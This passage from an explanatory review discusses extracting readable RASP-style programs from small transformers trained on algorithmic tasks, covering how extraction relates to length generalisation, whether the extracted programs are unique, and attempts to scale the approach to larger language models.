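Two of the finished programs fall below the 90 per cent threshold, but Huang and colleagues count them as successes because they apply the threshold before the final simplification. This doesn't change the number of solved tasks, since both tasks have another model whose finished program passes.

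The short programs also leave a lot out of the code. The first line of the sorting program refers to a table of more than 22,500 numbers, though the table has a simple pattern in which each number attends most strongly to slightly larger numbers. The model writes its answer one number at a time, so when sorting 10, 15, 4, 9, it attends to 10 after writing 9 and writes 10 next. Friedman and colleagues' sorting program instead contained a head that predicted from typical positions. The two tasks differ, however, because Huang and colleagues' lists have no repeated numbers and their model has access to what it has already written.

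### Does generalisation predict extraction?

Huang and colleagues infer that models which generalise often contain simple programs, while the others rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". The best evidence comes from comparing models trained on the same task, such as two one-layer models with four heads that were trained to count from one number to another and differed only in learning rate. Extraction produced a program from the model that got 94.8 per cent of the longest inputs right, but not from the other, which got none of them right. Across the 31 algorithmic models they list, extraction worked on the 13 that generalised and on none of the other 18. But 11 of the 31 are snapshots from two training runs, so the results aren't all independent.

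The pattern is less clean when only the random start varies. For each of eight tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models with the same settings. In this table, "graphs" are the sets of connections that remain after pruning:

| Task | Generalised | Extracted | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
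| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversal, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Extraction produced a program for at least three models that did not generalise, two on the interleaved votes and one on reversal. It failed for three models that correctly copied long strings.

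A failed extraction doesn't prove that a model has no short program, because most failures happen when layer normalisation can't be made linear. Extraction failed for this reason on five of the formal-language models that got every test input right at all lengths. One of them checks brackets nested at most three deep, although extraction worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Even when Huang and colleagues left layer normalisation in place, they couldn't prune most of the models where extraction had failed to a few connections, which gives some support to their view that those models are more entangled.

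Another of the five solves a version of the memory-cell task, which has no C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have scored perfectly because the test lacked hard cases, so a high score on long random inputs doesn't prove that a model has learned a general method.

The test is also harder for models that don't generalise, because the program has to reproduce the model's answers, including its mistakes, on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues repeated the extraction for six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, requiring a match only up to length 50. Extraction worked for three. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced the match to nearly zero. So some models that fail on long inputs do contain a short program for the lengths they were trained on, but it can't explain the failures because it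 stops matching the model at longer lengths.

Other experiments support the link between C-RASP and generalisation, but they measure only the models' behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained on strings of up to 200 symbols, tested up to 500, and found the same split between languages inside and outside C-RASP, which also held across random starts. Generalisation has limits even for the successful models. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that performance always gets worse at long enough lengths, and Huang and colleagues tested only up to three times the training length.

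### Extraction compared with restricted training

Unlike a Transformer Program's code, a finished D-RASP program only approximates its model, so proving the program correct would not prove the model correct. Simplification can remove the model's mistakes from the code. The model for brackets nested at most twelve deep got 2.6 per cent of the longest strings wrong, but its finished program was right on nearly every test string. The program might therefore not contain the cause of those errors.

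Extraction doesn't change how the model is trained, so the model keeps its full accuracy and training never has to turn blended choices into discrete ones. Extraction does add work after training. Each pruning stage can take up to 5,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues repeat the stages with many values of λ. Finding a model that yields a program may also require many training runs, since only one of ten random starts yielded one on the counting task. There is no matched comparison with the total computing time of restricted training.

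Restricted training covers more kinds of task than extraction from standard transformers. Any Transformer Program can be converted into code, even if it performs badly, and Friedman and colleagues' models include classifiers for real text. Huang and colleagues' extraction method worked only on some models, all of them trained on formal tasks.

Reversal is the most interesting case for extraction because Transformer Programs do badly on it at 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues' standard transformers perfectly reversed more than 99 per cent of inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, and one of these models was converted into a nine-line program. For example, after outputting 9 and 6 to reverse the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the program finds the 6 in the input and copies the number before it, 23.

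This method works without the input's length or any subtraction, but only if no symbol occurs twice. Friedman and colleagues' inputs could contain repeats, and their models had to produce all the output symbols at once. The comparison shows that ordinary training can produce a readable program for one form of reversal, but because the tasks differ, it doesn't show that removing the restriction would solve Friedman and colleagues' version.

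### Whether an extracted program is unique

Different programs can give the same answers, so a high match accuracy doesn't prove that a program describes how the model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned to tell whether two bits differ. Many different parts of it could each do the whole task alone, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also perfectly passed a stricter test, which checks that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding value in the network.

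D-RASP extraction starts from an exact translation of the network's calculations, so it is more constrained than a search for any program with the right outputs. Pruning and simplification weaken the correspondence between the program and the network, because each change only has to preserve the outputs well enough.

The programs were still fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every sufficiently faithful pruning run gave the published program. For 17, each run kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections. The ten models for finding the most frequent symbol had seven different graphs after pruning but all gave the same program, because the code doesn't record which head performs an operation.

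Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a task) for copying a token from earlier in the text. Repeated runs on the same kind of input selected different connections, but the resulting circuits were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance. A difference between two extracted graphs is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently.

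Sometimes the programs differ in substance. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from a single training run, in which a model learned to copy strings where no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. After 3,300 steps, the model compared the current and previous symbols in two separate operations and added the scores. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable and then compared those combinations. Both versions copied long strings almost perfectly, so the change can't be detected from their accuracy.

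*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows how to compare two models without writing a program for either. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test changes parts of one model that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the altered copy's internal vectors are closer to the original's than to the other model's. Scores range from 0, when the test can always tell the two models apart, to 1, when it can't.

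The researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. The researchers turned each program into 100 networks, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same program, but averaged 0.43 between the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Huang and colleagues compare their extracted programs by graph and code, and don't report using such a test.

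### Larger models

The models in Huang and colleagues' study have at most four layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They use absolute positions, meaning a separate learned vector for each position, whereas most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* describes the C-RASP guarantees as covering models with absolute positions or no position information.

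Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied. The model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying works like induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models.

Replacing individual attention heads scales more easily to larger models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. They then chose the best-fitting function for each head from all the functions the model had written. Predicted and actual attention overlapped by an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

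Replacing a quarter of the heads with these functions raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. But deleting the same heads hurt question-answering scores about as little as replacing them did, until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in a smaller Llama model. Many of the replaced heads therefore contributed little to these tasks. The functions also reproduce only where a head attends. Ordinary neural network weights still determine what information it copies and make up all the feed-forward layers.
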